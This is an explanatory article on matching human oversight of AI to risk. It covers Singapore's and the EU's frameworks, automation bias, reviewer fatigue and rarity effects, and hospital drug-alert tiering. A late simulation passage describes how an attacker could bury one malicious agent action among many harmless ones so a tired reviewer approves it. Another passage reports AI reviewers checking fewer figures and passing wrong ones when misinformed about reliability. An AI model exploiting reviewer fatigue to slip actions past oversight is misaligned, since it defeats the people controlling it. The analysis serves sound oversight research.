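# Does matching human oversight to the probability and severity of harm work when reviewers stop paying attention?

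## The rule that ties human oversight to probability and severity of harm

Risk-based human oversight means that an organisation using artificial intelligence (AI) to make or support decisions involves people more where the risk is greater. The organisation assesses risk by estimating how likely a decision is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Human involvement can range from a person approving every decision before anything happens to the system running with nobody able to step in. Tiering means sorting decisions into classes by risk and giving each class its own amount or kind of review.

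Expert attention is scarce and many automated decisions can do little damage, so it makes sense to focus human review where a mistake would do the most harm. But this works only if the people assigned to the risky decisions examine them, and someone who has just approved several hundred correct recommendations in a row may not be examining much. Much of the evidence on whether matching oversight to risk still works under these conditions comes from hospitals, where software has graded its warnings by severity for about two decades and recorded what clinicians did next.

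The clearest official statement of the rule is in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) for organisations in any sector that deploy AI at scale. Organisations are to start with their commercial aims, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weigh these against the risks. Some risks fall on individuals, some on the organisation's reputation, and some appear only at the level of a group. For example, if enough investors follow the same stock recommendation algorithm, they may trade as a herd and make the market more volatile. The organisation should document its assessment, review it periodically, and use it to choose among three levels of human involvement.

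### The three levels

**Human-in-the-loop** means that the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person actively approves the recommendation. In PDPC's example, a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision. The system has to supply enough information for an informed choice, such as the factors it used and their weights.

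**Human-over-the-loop**, also called human-on-the-loop, means that the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can take over, for instance when the model fails. The example given is GPS navigation, where the system plans the route and the driver can change the settings during the trip because of congestion. This example is slightly odd because the driver picks from several routes and steers the whole way, so a bad instruction has no effect unless the driver follows it. A payment system that sends money while an employee watches a dashboard would fit the definition better.

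**Human-out-of-the-loop** means the system decides and acts, and no person can override individual decisions. An online shop that suggests products based on customers' profiles works this way, and an airline whose software forecasts demand and adjusts the flight schedule may too.

The first two levels differ in what happens when the human does nothing. A human-in-the-loop system stops until someone approves the next step, while a human-over-the-loop system carries on unless someone intervenes. Requiring approval is therefore much safer when the human is absent, but it helps less when the human is inattentive, because an approver who clicks "yes" without reading delays the system but otherwise leaves it running as a human-out-of-the-loop system.

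### The matrix and its empty cells

PDPC offers a two-by-two matrix for choosing a level of oversight. The vertical axis is the severity of harm to an individual or organisation from a decision about them, and the horizontal axis is the probability of that harm. Each axis is split into high and low, with no numerical threshold between them. Each sector must define harm and decide how to calculate it, because a wrong diagnosis in a hospital raises very different concerns from a wrong recommendation in a clothing shop.

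The cells of the matrix carry only their own coordinates ("high severity, low probability" and so on). The Commission assigns no level of oversight to them in the general version, and its one worked example fills in only the bottom row:

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity of harm** | No level assigned | No level assigned |
| **Low severity of harm** | Human-out-of-the-loop, in the worked example | Human-out-of-the-loop, in the worked example |

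The example is an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations. The possible harm is a recommendation that doesn't match what the customer wants. Its probability depends on how good the system is, but its severity is low, which is enough to justify leaving people out of the decision. The Commission calls this a simple illustration and suggests that organisations try the method on harder cases. Versions of the matrix with a level of oversight in every cell come from later summaries.

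Severity is low in this example because customers ultimately decide whether to buy. Even the lowest tier therefore depends a little on someone paying attention to the machine's output, though that person is a customer rather than an employee of the shop.

There are only hints for the top row. The doctor's case suggests that a person should approve each decision. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises that a person be able to take control and have enough information to decide meaningfully. Where human control is impossible, it advises that the system be able to shut down safely. Neither passage settles whether severe but improbable harm calls for approval or supervision. That cell is the hardest for a reviewer, who will almost never see an error in it.

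In a footnote, PDPC adds other considerations to probability and severity: the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), whether it is reversible, whether the victim can obtain recourse, and whether it is feasible or meaningful to involve a person at all. Feasibility can conflict with the other considerations. A driverless car can kill someone, which is a reason for the closest oversight, yet PDPC names driverless vehicles, along with high-speed financial trading, as a case where a human in the loop would be impractical.

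At Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing company, feasibility and severity both supported allocating trips without human approval. Its software makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, so at five seconds per review, Grab would need more than 400 people reviewing at every moment of the day. A poor allocation also does little or no harm to life. Grab therefore chose human-out-of-the-loop and continuously reviews the model's performance instead of each allocation. Suade Labs, which sells software for financial regulatory reporting, keeps a person in the loop because reading its results takes legal or policy knowledge and a wrong recommendation could be expensive for the client.

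In this part of the guidance, PDPC covers the information reviewers should receive and the power they should have to intervene, but it does not discuss whether the person in the loop will keep checking. The word "meaningful" in the footnote is about as close as it comes to addressing their attention.

### What changed for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) returned to the subject in January 2026 with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). AI agents are systems that plan and act over several steps, for example by updating a customer database or making a payment. The framework still treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Reversibility, previously in a footnote, is now in the main list of factors affecting impact, along with the agent's access to sensitive data and its ability to modify data as well as read it. The factors affecting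 likelihood include the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems and the agent's autonomy.

Four levels of human involvement replace the earlier three. A person may approve every step; work alongside the agent and approve significant steps; approve only at critical steps or failures; or just observe, perhaps with an audit afterwards. Each action is now graded, rather than the system as a whole. IMDA wants checkpoints where a human must approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as for any purchase above a set amount.

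This scheme is circular. More autonomy raises the likelihood of error, and the level of human involvement is one of the two main things that determine autonomy. An organisation that follows the list literally can therefore lower its risk estimate by adding an approval step, even if the approver reads nothing.

The 2026 text discusses reviewers' attention much more openly than its predecessor. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale and warns that reviewers are susceptible to "alert fatigue and automation bias". It recommends short, digestible approval requests, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of whether the oversight works. The January version did not explain how to run such an audit.

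The May 2026 revision of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, version 1.5, also warns that requiring people to oversee agents continuously can cause automation bias and alert fatigue. It proposes measuring how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean rubber-stamping, and how long they take, since short times may mean bias or fatigue.

These are sensible things to log, but the first is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong. If it errs in one action out of 200, a perfect reviewer, who rejects every wrong action and no right ones, rejects 0.5% of actions, while a reviewer who approves everything rejects none. There is about a 60% chance that 100 reviewed actions contain no errors, in which case the two reviewers have identical records. The detection rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer notices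 and corrects, would distinguish them, but measuring it requires an independent way of knowing which actions were wrong.

The revision also contains a fuller example of tiering than the 2020 guidance. Dayos, an automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step, but not on how likely a mistake was. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, where the agent proposes a fix, the user who asked for help confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts. For the top 10%, which includes security changes, Dayos doesn't add a reviewer but bars the agent from acting at all. IMDA doesn't report how many wrong fixes the engineers catch.

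### The same rule in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes a version of the rule binding law. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), the same two axes as Singapore's matrix. Its oversight provision covers only high-risk systems and requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Providers must also supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Act is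 stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though member states can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The high-risk obligations do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

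### Complacency, automation bias and alert fatigue

Three terms for failing attention recur in this field, and writers often use them loosely.

**Automation complacency** is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has been reliable. Someone who glances at one in fifty outputs from a system that rarely errs, on a task where errors do little harm, may be using their time well. A reviewer can be complacent for months without consequence, because the term describes how they check, not whether anything goes wrong.

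**Automation bias** is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a doctor might accept an incorrect diagnosis from software, or overlook a dangerous dose because no warning appeared. The bias becomes visible only when the system is wrong. Complacency can cause it, but a person can also examine the advice carefully and be persuaded by it.

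**Alert fatigue** is a fall in appropriate responses to warnings after exposure to many of them, or to many irrelevant ones. It typically develops when reviewers learn that a system's warnings are nearly always irrelevant, whereas complacency develops when they learn that the system is nearly always right. The same clinician can have both problems, dismissing the warnings that appear and treating the absence of a warning as proof that an order is safe.

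IMDA defines automation bias as a tendency to over-trust a system, especially one that has performed reliably in the past. This definition combines the first two, but separating them is useful here because tiering does not affect all three in the same way. Fewer requests for review should reduce fatigue, but they don't give a reviewer a new reason to doubt a system that has been right for months.

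### Why hospitals are a fair test, and where the comparison is weak

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. For example, a drug interaction alert warns that two drugs ordered for the same patient may be harmful together. Many hospitals tier these alerts by severity. A mild interaction may produce a passive note, a more serious one a message that interrupts the clinician, and the most serious a hard stop, which blocks the order outright. Like the Singaporean rule, this system requires more human attention as the harm gets worse. The reviewers are trained professionals whose decisions affect real patients, and the software logs each response, so researchers can count what reviewers did instead of asking them.

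The weakness of the comparison with hospital alerts is that the roles are reversed. Most alerts have a machine checking a human's order, whereas AI oversight has a human checking the machine's work. When a doctor ignores an alert, the doctor's own considered decision stands, which may well have been correct. When an approver ignores an AI agent's mistake, the mistake goes through. Override rates also have to be read differently. In a hospital, an override means proceeding with an order despite a warning, and a very high rate is a cause for concern. In IMDA's guidance, it means rejecting what the agent proposed, and a low rate is worrying.

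An alert also points to the suspected problem, even if it is usually a false alarm. An AI system's errors usually look like its correct outputs, so the reviewer has to find them without an alert. Alert logs are therefore good evidence of whether people respond differently to different tiers and how large numbers of warnings affect them, but weak evidence of whether a reviewer would notice an unflagged error. Testing that requires studies in which the machine gives advice and some of it is wrong.

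## A model of what the rule assumes about the reviewer

The detection rate can go into the same arithmetic as probability and severity. For a class of similar decisions,

expected harm = n × p × s × (1 − d)

where n is the number of decisions, p is the probability that the system gets one wrong, s is the harm a wrong decision does if it goes through, and d is the detection rate. A reviewer who catches everything has d = 1, and no harm gets through. One who approves everything has d = 0, which is the same as having no reviewer. The formula leaves out the reviewer's time and the harm from rejecting decisions that were right, both of which count against reviewing more.

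PDPC's matrix sorts decisions by p and s but leaves out d. An organisation that uses it to decide where to put reviewers is in effect assuming that d is high and stays the same no matter how many decisions arrive or how rarely one is wrong.

Here is an invented example, in arbitrary units of harm:

| Class | Decisions (n) | Error probability (p) | Severity (s) | Expected harm with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
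| Severe | 1,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mild | 9,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 180 |

If a reviewer checks all 10,000 decisions and catches 30% of the errors in each class, the remaining harm is 1,180 × 0.7 = 826. If they review only the severe class and catch a fraction d of its errors, the remaining harm is 1,000 × (1 − d) + 180. This is below 826 only if d is above about 0.354.

The required improvement is small compared with the 90% cut in work. Reviewing the mild class prevented only 54 units of harm (30% of 180), and each extra percentage point of detection in the severe class prevents 10. But if d stays at 0.3, tiering leaves 880 units of harm, which is more than reviewing everything leaves.

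Total harm is 1.18 times the harm in the severe class, so d has to rise by 18% of its starting value. A reviewer who caught half of all errors would need to reach 59%. One who caught more than about 85% could not improve enough, because d cannot exceed 1. So if reviewers are as good as the rule assumes, tiering saves labour but doesn't make anyone safer than reviewing everything would. The safety argument for tiering depends on attention being scarce, and on the attention saved on mild cases going to severe ones.

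There are good reasons to expect d to vary. It may fall as the volume of reviews grows, as the system builds up a record of being right, and as errors become rarer. The last two both result from a low p, but they can lower d in different ways. A reviewer who trusts the system may not look, and one who does look may fail to recognise an error because they rarely see one. In the example, tiering cuts the reviewer's workload by 90% but also makes errors rarer within it, from 1.9% of decisions to 1%, because most of the errors were in the mild class.

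### Why rare, severe errors are the hardest to catch

A class with a hundredth of the severe class's error rate and a hundred times its severity (p = 0.0001, s = 10,000) has the same expected harm per decision, so the formula gives no reason to treat the two classes differently. But someone who reviews 50 of these decisions a day will meet an error about once in 200 working days. If they catch 30% of errors, they will catch one roughly every three years. Their employer will also have almost no data for estimating d.

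Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They have found that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, which they call the **prevalence effect**. In an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

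*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated two reasons people miss targets. One is poor sensitivity, meaning they can't easily tell targets from everything else, and the other is a strict criterion, meaning they want a lot of evidence before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people want more evidence, shifting the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations. This may be an overestimate, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

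It is reasonable to want more evidence when errors are rare, because most things that look wrong will then turn out to be fine. In signal detection theory, the framework behind these two measures, the criterion that minimizes expected loss depends on (1 − p)/p multiplied by the loss from a false alarm and divided by the loss from a miss. At p = 0.01, the first term is 99. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two cancel, and the reviewer should be as ready to object as they would be if half the cases were wrong and both mistakes were equally bad.

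The risk rule depends on reviewers letting severity make up for rarity. Some evidence suggests that people do this only partly. When the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* set reward against prevalence, prevalence had the stronger effect, though unequal rewards did help people find rare targets. A laboratory reward matters much less than a patient's life, so severity may have more influence in a hospital.

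A different explanation is that people stop paying attention when there is nothing to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each, with a target present on either 10% or 50% of trials. They followed a quarter of the trials with a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. On trials with a target, people in the 10% group reported more mind wandering, and once the analysis included mind wandering, prevalence added little to predictions of who would miss the target. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity probably has some direct effect. They measured mind wandering without manipulating it, so the study can't establish that it caused the misses.

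How well tiering works depends on which explanation is right. A shorter queue might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but it gives a reviewer who has learned that errors are rare no reason to be more suspicious.

Obvious remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

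Adding reviewers can even increase the share of errors missed, depending on how an organisation combines their judgements. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half of the targets at 10% prevalence, and pooling more people's judgements raised the miss rate. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of errors (d = 0.3), a majority vote of three catches only 22%, while two reviewers who can each block a decision catch 51%. The EU's two-person check on biometric matches lets either person block a decision, since both must confirm the match. Its real benefit is probably smaller than 51% suggests, because rarity biases both people in the same direction.

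It is hard to know how much of this applies to checking AI. Judging whether a treatment recommendation is sound is not much like spotting a T. Most of the experiments also used prevalences of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some recent experiments, including one on road hazards, the shift disappeared without such feedback. Many people who approve AI outputs seldom hear how their approvals turned out, so the laboratory figures may be too pessimistic for them.

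### Complacency as a way of allocating attention

Reviewers usually have other work. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely by where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with monitoring an automated one. A ward doctor who has to see patients and also confirm a program's dose suggestions will tend to spend less time on the suggestions, which are nearly always right, and more on the patients. On most days nothing goes wrong, so the doctor has no reason to change.

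On this account, deleting the mild reviews doesn't raise d by itself. It frees some time, which goes to whichever task is most pressing. If the hospital responds by giving the doctor more patients, detection in the severe class may stay the same, and the worked example then gives 880 instead of 826.

Even reviewers who pay full attention may lack the skills to oversee AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI erodes those skills. If they are right, d will fall over months or years, and a shorter queue won't prevent it.

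### When checking less is rational

Some researchers object to calling any of this complacency. Checking takes time, which is better used elsewhere if the system is almost never wrong. To show that someone checks too little, one first has to work out how much they should check.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does this for a reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including the time that missed errors cost later. If the draft in front of them contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes and missing one costs 600. These figures give a cut-off error rate of 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Below it, the best amount of checking is none. Above it, the best checking time is κ multiplied by the natural logarithm of the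 error rate divided by the cut-off. The detection rates in this table follow from the same formulas:

| System's error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Share of drafts with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who catches 15% of errors may therefore be doing exactly what they should, so a low detection rate alone doesn't prove complacency. In the last column, improving the system from a 10% error rate to 1% doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, because the reviewer spends less time checking, which offsets the whole improvement.

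The same formulas support matching review to severity. If a missed error causes a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the cut-off falls to about 0.08%, and at a 1% error rate the best reviewer spends 12 minutes on each draft and catches 92% of errors. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer cares about the full loss, whoever bears it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker chooses whether to give a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, and weighs success and failure differently from the institution. In one illustration, a failure is a loss of 6 for the worker and 12 for the institution. Such a worker can rationally delegate the task and check so little that the institution ends up worse off than it was without AI, even though the worker is unbiased and knows how good the AI is. A small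 difference in a worker's ability to verify can also switch their best choice from doing the work by hand to delegating it and checking the result.

Combining the two models gives a rough idea of how large the problem could be. If a missed error is as bad as losing 6,000 minutes but the reviewer feels only a tenth of that loss, then at a 1% error rate they will catch 15% of errors instead of 92%. When a decision is moved into the top tier, the reviewer learns that the organisation considers it serious. Whether d rises depends on how far the reviewer comes to share that concern and how much time they get.

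Some evidence suggests that people do weigh effort against the consequences of errors in this way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which participants engaged more with checking AI output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more salient. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents told interviewers that they adjusted their checking to the stakes and the time available, and that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. But one of them noticed that their checking had slipped only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which sounds more like a lapse than a decision.

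The rational defence also requires the reviewer to know the error rate, and someone who has stopped checking learns very little about it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate was below the cut-off. Overconfidence wastes more time than underconfidence. At error rates high enough for both kinds of reviewer to check something, a reviewer who believes the system is ten times better than it is wastes 33.5 minutes per task, while one who believes it is ten times worse wastes 7. Lijo tested overconfidence only on AI reviewers. When told that the system drafting financial briefs erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

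Modellers also disagree about what rational checking is. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation and finds that it is the same however reliable the automation is. By that standard, people with consistently reliable automation monitored inefficiently, which looks like complacency, except that they became more efficient over time. Anyone who calls a reviewer complacent or rational relies on a calculation of this kind, and the answer can depend on which downsides it includes.

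### A simulation in which reviewing everything is less safe

Unlike the models discussed so far, the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) includes a reviewer who tires. In it, a coding agent proposes actions such as installing a package or deleting files, and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest are escalated to wait for a person's approval. The test set has 125 actions and is deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counts the last two groups as dangerous. However, simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on the labels.

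The simulation represents the human reviewer as a formula. After ℓ reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), with a maximum of 1, where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews. The probability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 20% after 40 more. It never recovers, so the simulation doesn't capture the effect of breaks.

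Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions to escalate that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For comparison, Turan also calculated the policy with the lowest loss if reviewers don't get fatigued, counting a wrongly allowed action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That policy escalates almost everything, so the advice for the same 125 actions depends on whether the model includes fatigue.

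This is a modelling result, as Turan stresses, and no human took part. The pattern follows largely from assuming that reviewers tire, but it also depends on informative risk scores. The modelled reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions when exhausted, so every extra review does some good. If the risk scores were random and the actions came in random order, escalating everything would be best. Holding some actions back helps only because the scores are informative enough to keep many safe ones out of the queue, which lets the reviewer reach the dangerous ones while still fresh. A tiering scheme that sorts risks badly would lose this benefit.

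The percentages shouldn't guide policy. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set are dangerous, whereas in ordinary work nearly all would be safe, and the best share to escalate could be much lower. The simulated reviewer also responds only to volume. It doesn't become less suspicious when errors are rare, or more trusting after the agent has behaved well for a long time. The table counts every dangerous action equally, so letting through one that only needed approval counts the same as letting through one that should have been blocked. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the true figures for a reviewer who tired in this way would be worse.

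The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a policy that escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attacker a 40% chance of getting the malicious one approved. If the policy escalates only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer stays fresh until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions. The attacker's chances then rise, and by about 250 actions they reach the same ceiling as under the first policy, roughly 80%.

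### Predictions that records of real reviewers can test

If the rule's implicit assumption is right, reviewers will catch most errors in the top tier, and it won't matter much how many other cases they see or how rare the errors are. The other accounts predict different failures, and they disagree about what would help:

- Fatigue implies that people who get more warnings respond appropriately to a smaller share of them. Removing minor warnings should then improve responses to the serious ones. For tiering to reduce harm, that improvement has to outweigh the errors that now go unreviewed.
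- If rarity is the main problem, reviewers with equal workloads will miss more where errors are less common. Removing minor cases may do little, or may backfire if those cases contained most of the errors. Planting known errors among the real cases should help.
- A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits will override a type of warning more often when it is usually wrong. Severity labels will change behaviour only where people believe them, and making checks quicker should raise detection.
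- Trust built up by a reliable system should make people accept more wrong advice after a long run of correct advice. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account this should be worst when they have other work to do, and experience should not protect them.

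## Studies of whether experts and databases agree on risk

Someone has to sort each case into the right tier before a reviewer sees it. Hospitals commonly rely on commercial drug interaction databases for much of this sorting. A database rates the severity of each interaction it lists, and the hospital's software can use that rating to choose the type of alert. If the severity of an interaction were well established, different databases would rate it roughly the same.

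### How far the databases disagree

Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, ran 130 prescriptions from a public hospital in the United Arab Emirates through three databases (Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com). The patients were taking anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. The databases flagged 1,143 different pairs of drugs. Only 107 pairs (9%) appeared in all three, and 799 (70%) appeared in just one. Overlap was also low in two other comparisons of three databases. Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, found 13% of interactions in all three, and Hecker, Frahm and colleagues (2022), in *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, found 19%.

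The 107 shared pairs received quite different ratings:

| | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Micromedex** | 3 | 39 | 65 |
| **Lexicomp** | 14 | 76 | 17 |
| **Drugs.com** | 5 | 78 | 24 |

Micromedex, Drugs.com and Lexicomp gave the same rating to only 39 of these drug pairs. A hospital that interrupts doctors only for major interactions would interrupt them for 65 of the pairs if it used Micromedex and for 17 if it used Lexicomp. When a patient takes the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with the anticoagulant dabigatran, Micromedex lists a major interaction and advises avoiding the combination, while the other two list a minor interaction that needs no action. Micromedex rates the interaction between the anticoagulant apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac as major, Drugs.com rates it as moderate, and Lexicomp rates it as minor.

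Researchers usually summarise agreement of this kind with a statistic called **kappa**, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree if they assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Shareef and colleagues report a kappa of 0.16 for severity. Their figures imply that two of the databases, picked at random, agree on about 56% of the shared pairs. Chance alone would produce about 48% agreement, because so many pairs are rated moderate. The databases therefore achieve about 8 of the roughly 52 percentage points available above chance.

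The databases disagree partly because Micromedex rates interactions higher across the board. A hospital could correct for that by moving its cut-off, but this would not fix the other problem, which is that the databases rank the drug pairs in different orders. The rank correlation was about 0.28 between Micromedex and each of the others, and 0.48 between Lexicomp and Drugs.com, where 1 would mean the same order.

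The kappa also leaves out the biggest disagreements, because it covers only the 107 shared pairs. For each of the other 1,036 pairs, at least one database had no warning. But Shareef and colleagues had to translate each publisher's terms into common categories, and they warn that a poor translation could have affected the results. They also didn't check the ratings against patient outcomes, so the study can't establish which database is right.

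### Agreement at the extremes

There is some evidence that databases agree on the worst cases, which would make disagreement about middling ones matter less. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017) compared First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*. Only 5% of 8.6 million drug pairs were in all three, but the severity rankings agreed more often than they disagreed, especially for "contraindicated" pairs, which doctors should almost never prescribe together. Each database also covered at least 99.8% of the alerts that a US government-sponsored list of high-priority interactions would generate.

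That list comes from *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai, Bell and colleagues, 2012), in which a panel of pharmacists, physicians and software developers agreed on 15 interactions that every electronic record system should warn about. In *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* (Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013), a panel also agreed on 33 low-priority interactions that don't justify interrupting anyone.

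A more recent comparison is less encouraging. In *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked up six common antidepressants in five databases. For sertraline, 565 interactions were rated severe by at least one database, but only six by all five. This is a harsh test of agreement, because Micromedex rated nearly everything it listed as severe. Lexi-Interact had the shortest list of severe interactions, and all five databases could not share more than that list contained. Even so, only 11% to 26% of the interactions on it, depending on the antidepressant, were rated severe by all five. Agreement about severity, measured with a statistic similar to kappa, was between 0.12 and 0.18. It rose only to between 0.22 and 0.33 when Xu and colleagues limited the analysis to interactions that at least one database rated severe.

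The two results are compatible because Xu's group counted "major" interactions as severe along with contraindicated ones, whereas Fung's group found the strongest agreement for contraindicated pairs alone. Experts probably agree about a short list of combinations that are almost always a bad idea, and much less about interactions one level less severe. A hospital could build a top tier from the 15 consensus interactions with some confidence, but it would still have to sort hundreds of others that some databases list as severe.

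Agreement can also depend partly on how a panel works. In a Delphi study, experts rate the same items more than once and usually see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. When German intensive-care pharmacists rated 88 interactions this way in *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, they reached consensus on 59% in the first round and 93% by the end of the second. They may have learned from each other, or some may have given way to the majority.

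### Why severity is hard to pin down

Using the same evidence might not settle the databases' differences, because severity isn't only a matter of pharmacology. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, reviewed 20 years of literature and presented the criteria they found to a panel from universities, database publishers, health systems and regulators. The panel considered five criteria most important: severity, probability, what the clinician would have to do about the interaction, the patient's characteristics, and the strength of the evidence.

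The experts thought severity should depend mainly on how a drug combination's risk compares with its benefit. That balance varies from patient to patient, and a database publisher has no information about the patient. A combination that is too risky for a mild complaint may be the best option for someone who is critically ill. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a Dutch group of intensive-care doctors and pharmacists judged only 62% of potential interaction alerts to be clinically relevant in their units.

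One panellist argued that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. On this view, an interaction could become more severe when a new alternative drug is released, even if the interaction's effects on the body stay the same. The argument makes sense if the rating is meant to guide doctors' decisions, but not if it is meant to describe the injury.

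Publishers also define severity levels differently. The Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former US service members, used two classes, "critical" and "significant", while First DataBank used three. In the system described in Elsevier's *What are Drug Interaction Severity Ratings?* (2020), the top level includes every combination that the official US prescribing information calls contraindicated, "regardless of other clinical data", so a cautious sentence on a drug label can be enough to put an interaction there.

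*A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, a proposed standard for describing interactions, drops severity and recommends categories based on what the clinician should do, such as "usually avoid". The 2013 panel had wanted alerts to include advice on managing an interaction, without that advice affecting the severity rating. Categories based on action may be clearer for clinicians but won't necessarily produce agreement. In the anticoagulant study, kappa for the recommended action was only 0.06, lower than for severity.

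### Hospital tiers leave out most of the probability

Hospital tiers are mostly based on severity, one of the two axes in Singapore's matrix. The experts in the 2013 criteria study considered the likelihood of harm just as important as severity, but harder to judge without knowing the patient. The likelihood depends on details such as the dose, timing and form of the drug. For example, some antibiotics are poorly absorbed if the patient takes them with certain minerals, but taking the two at different times prevents this. The antifungal drug itraconazole interacts with some stomach-acid medicines as a capsule but not as a solution. In a study of statins, which lower cholesterol, more than half of the alerts for 73 high-risk combinations were inappropriate because the software didn't account for dose limits.

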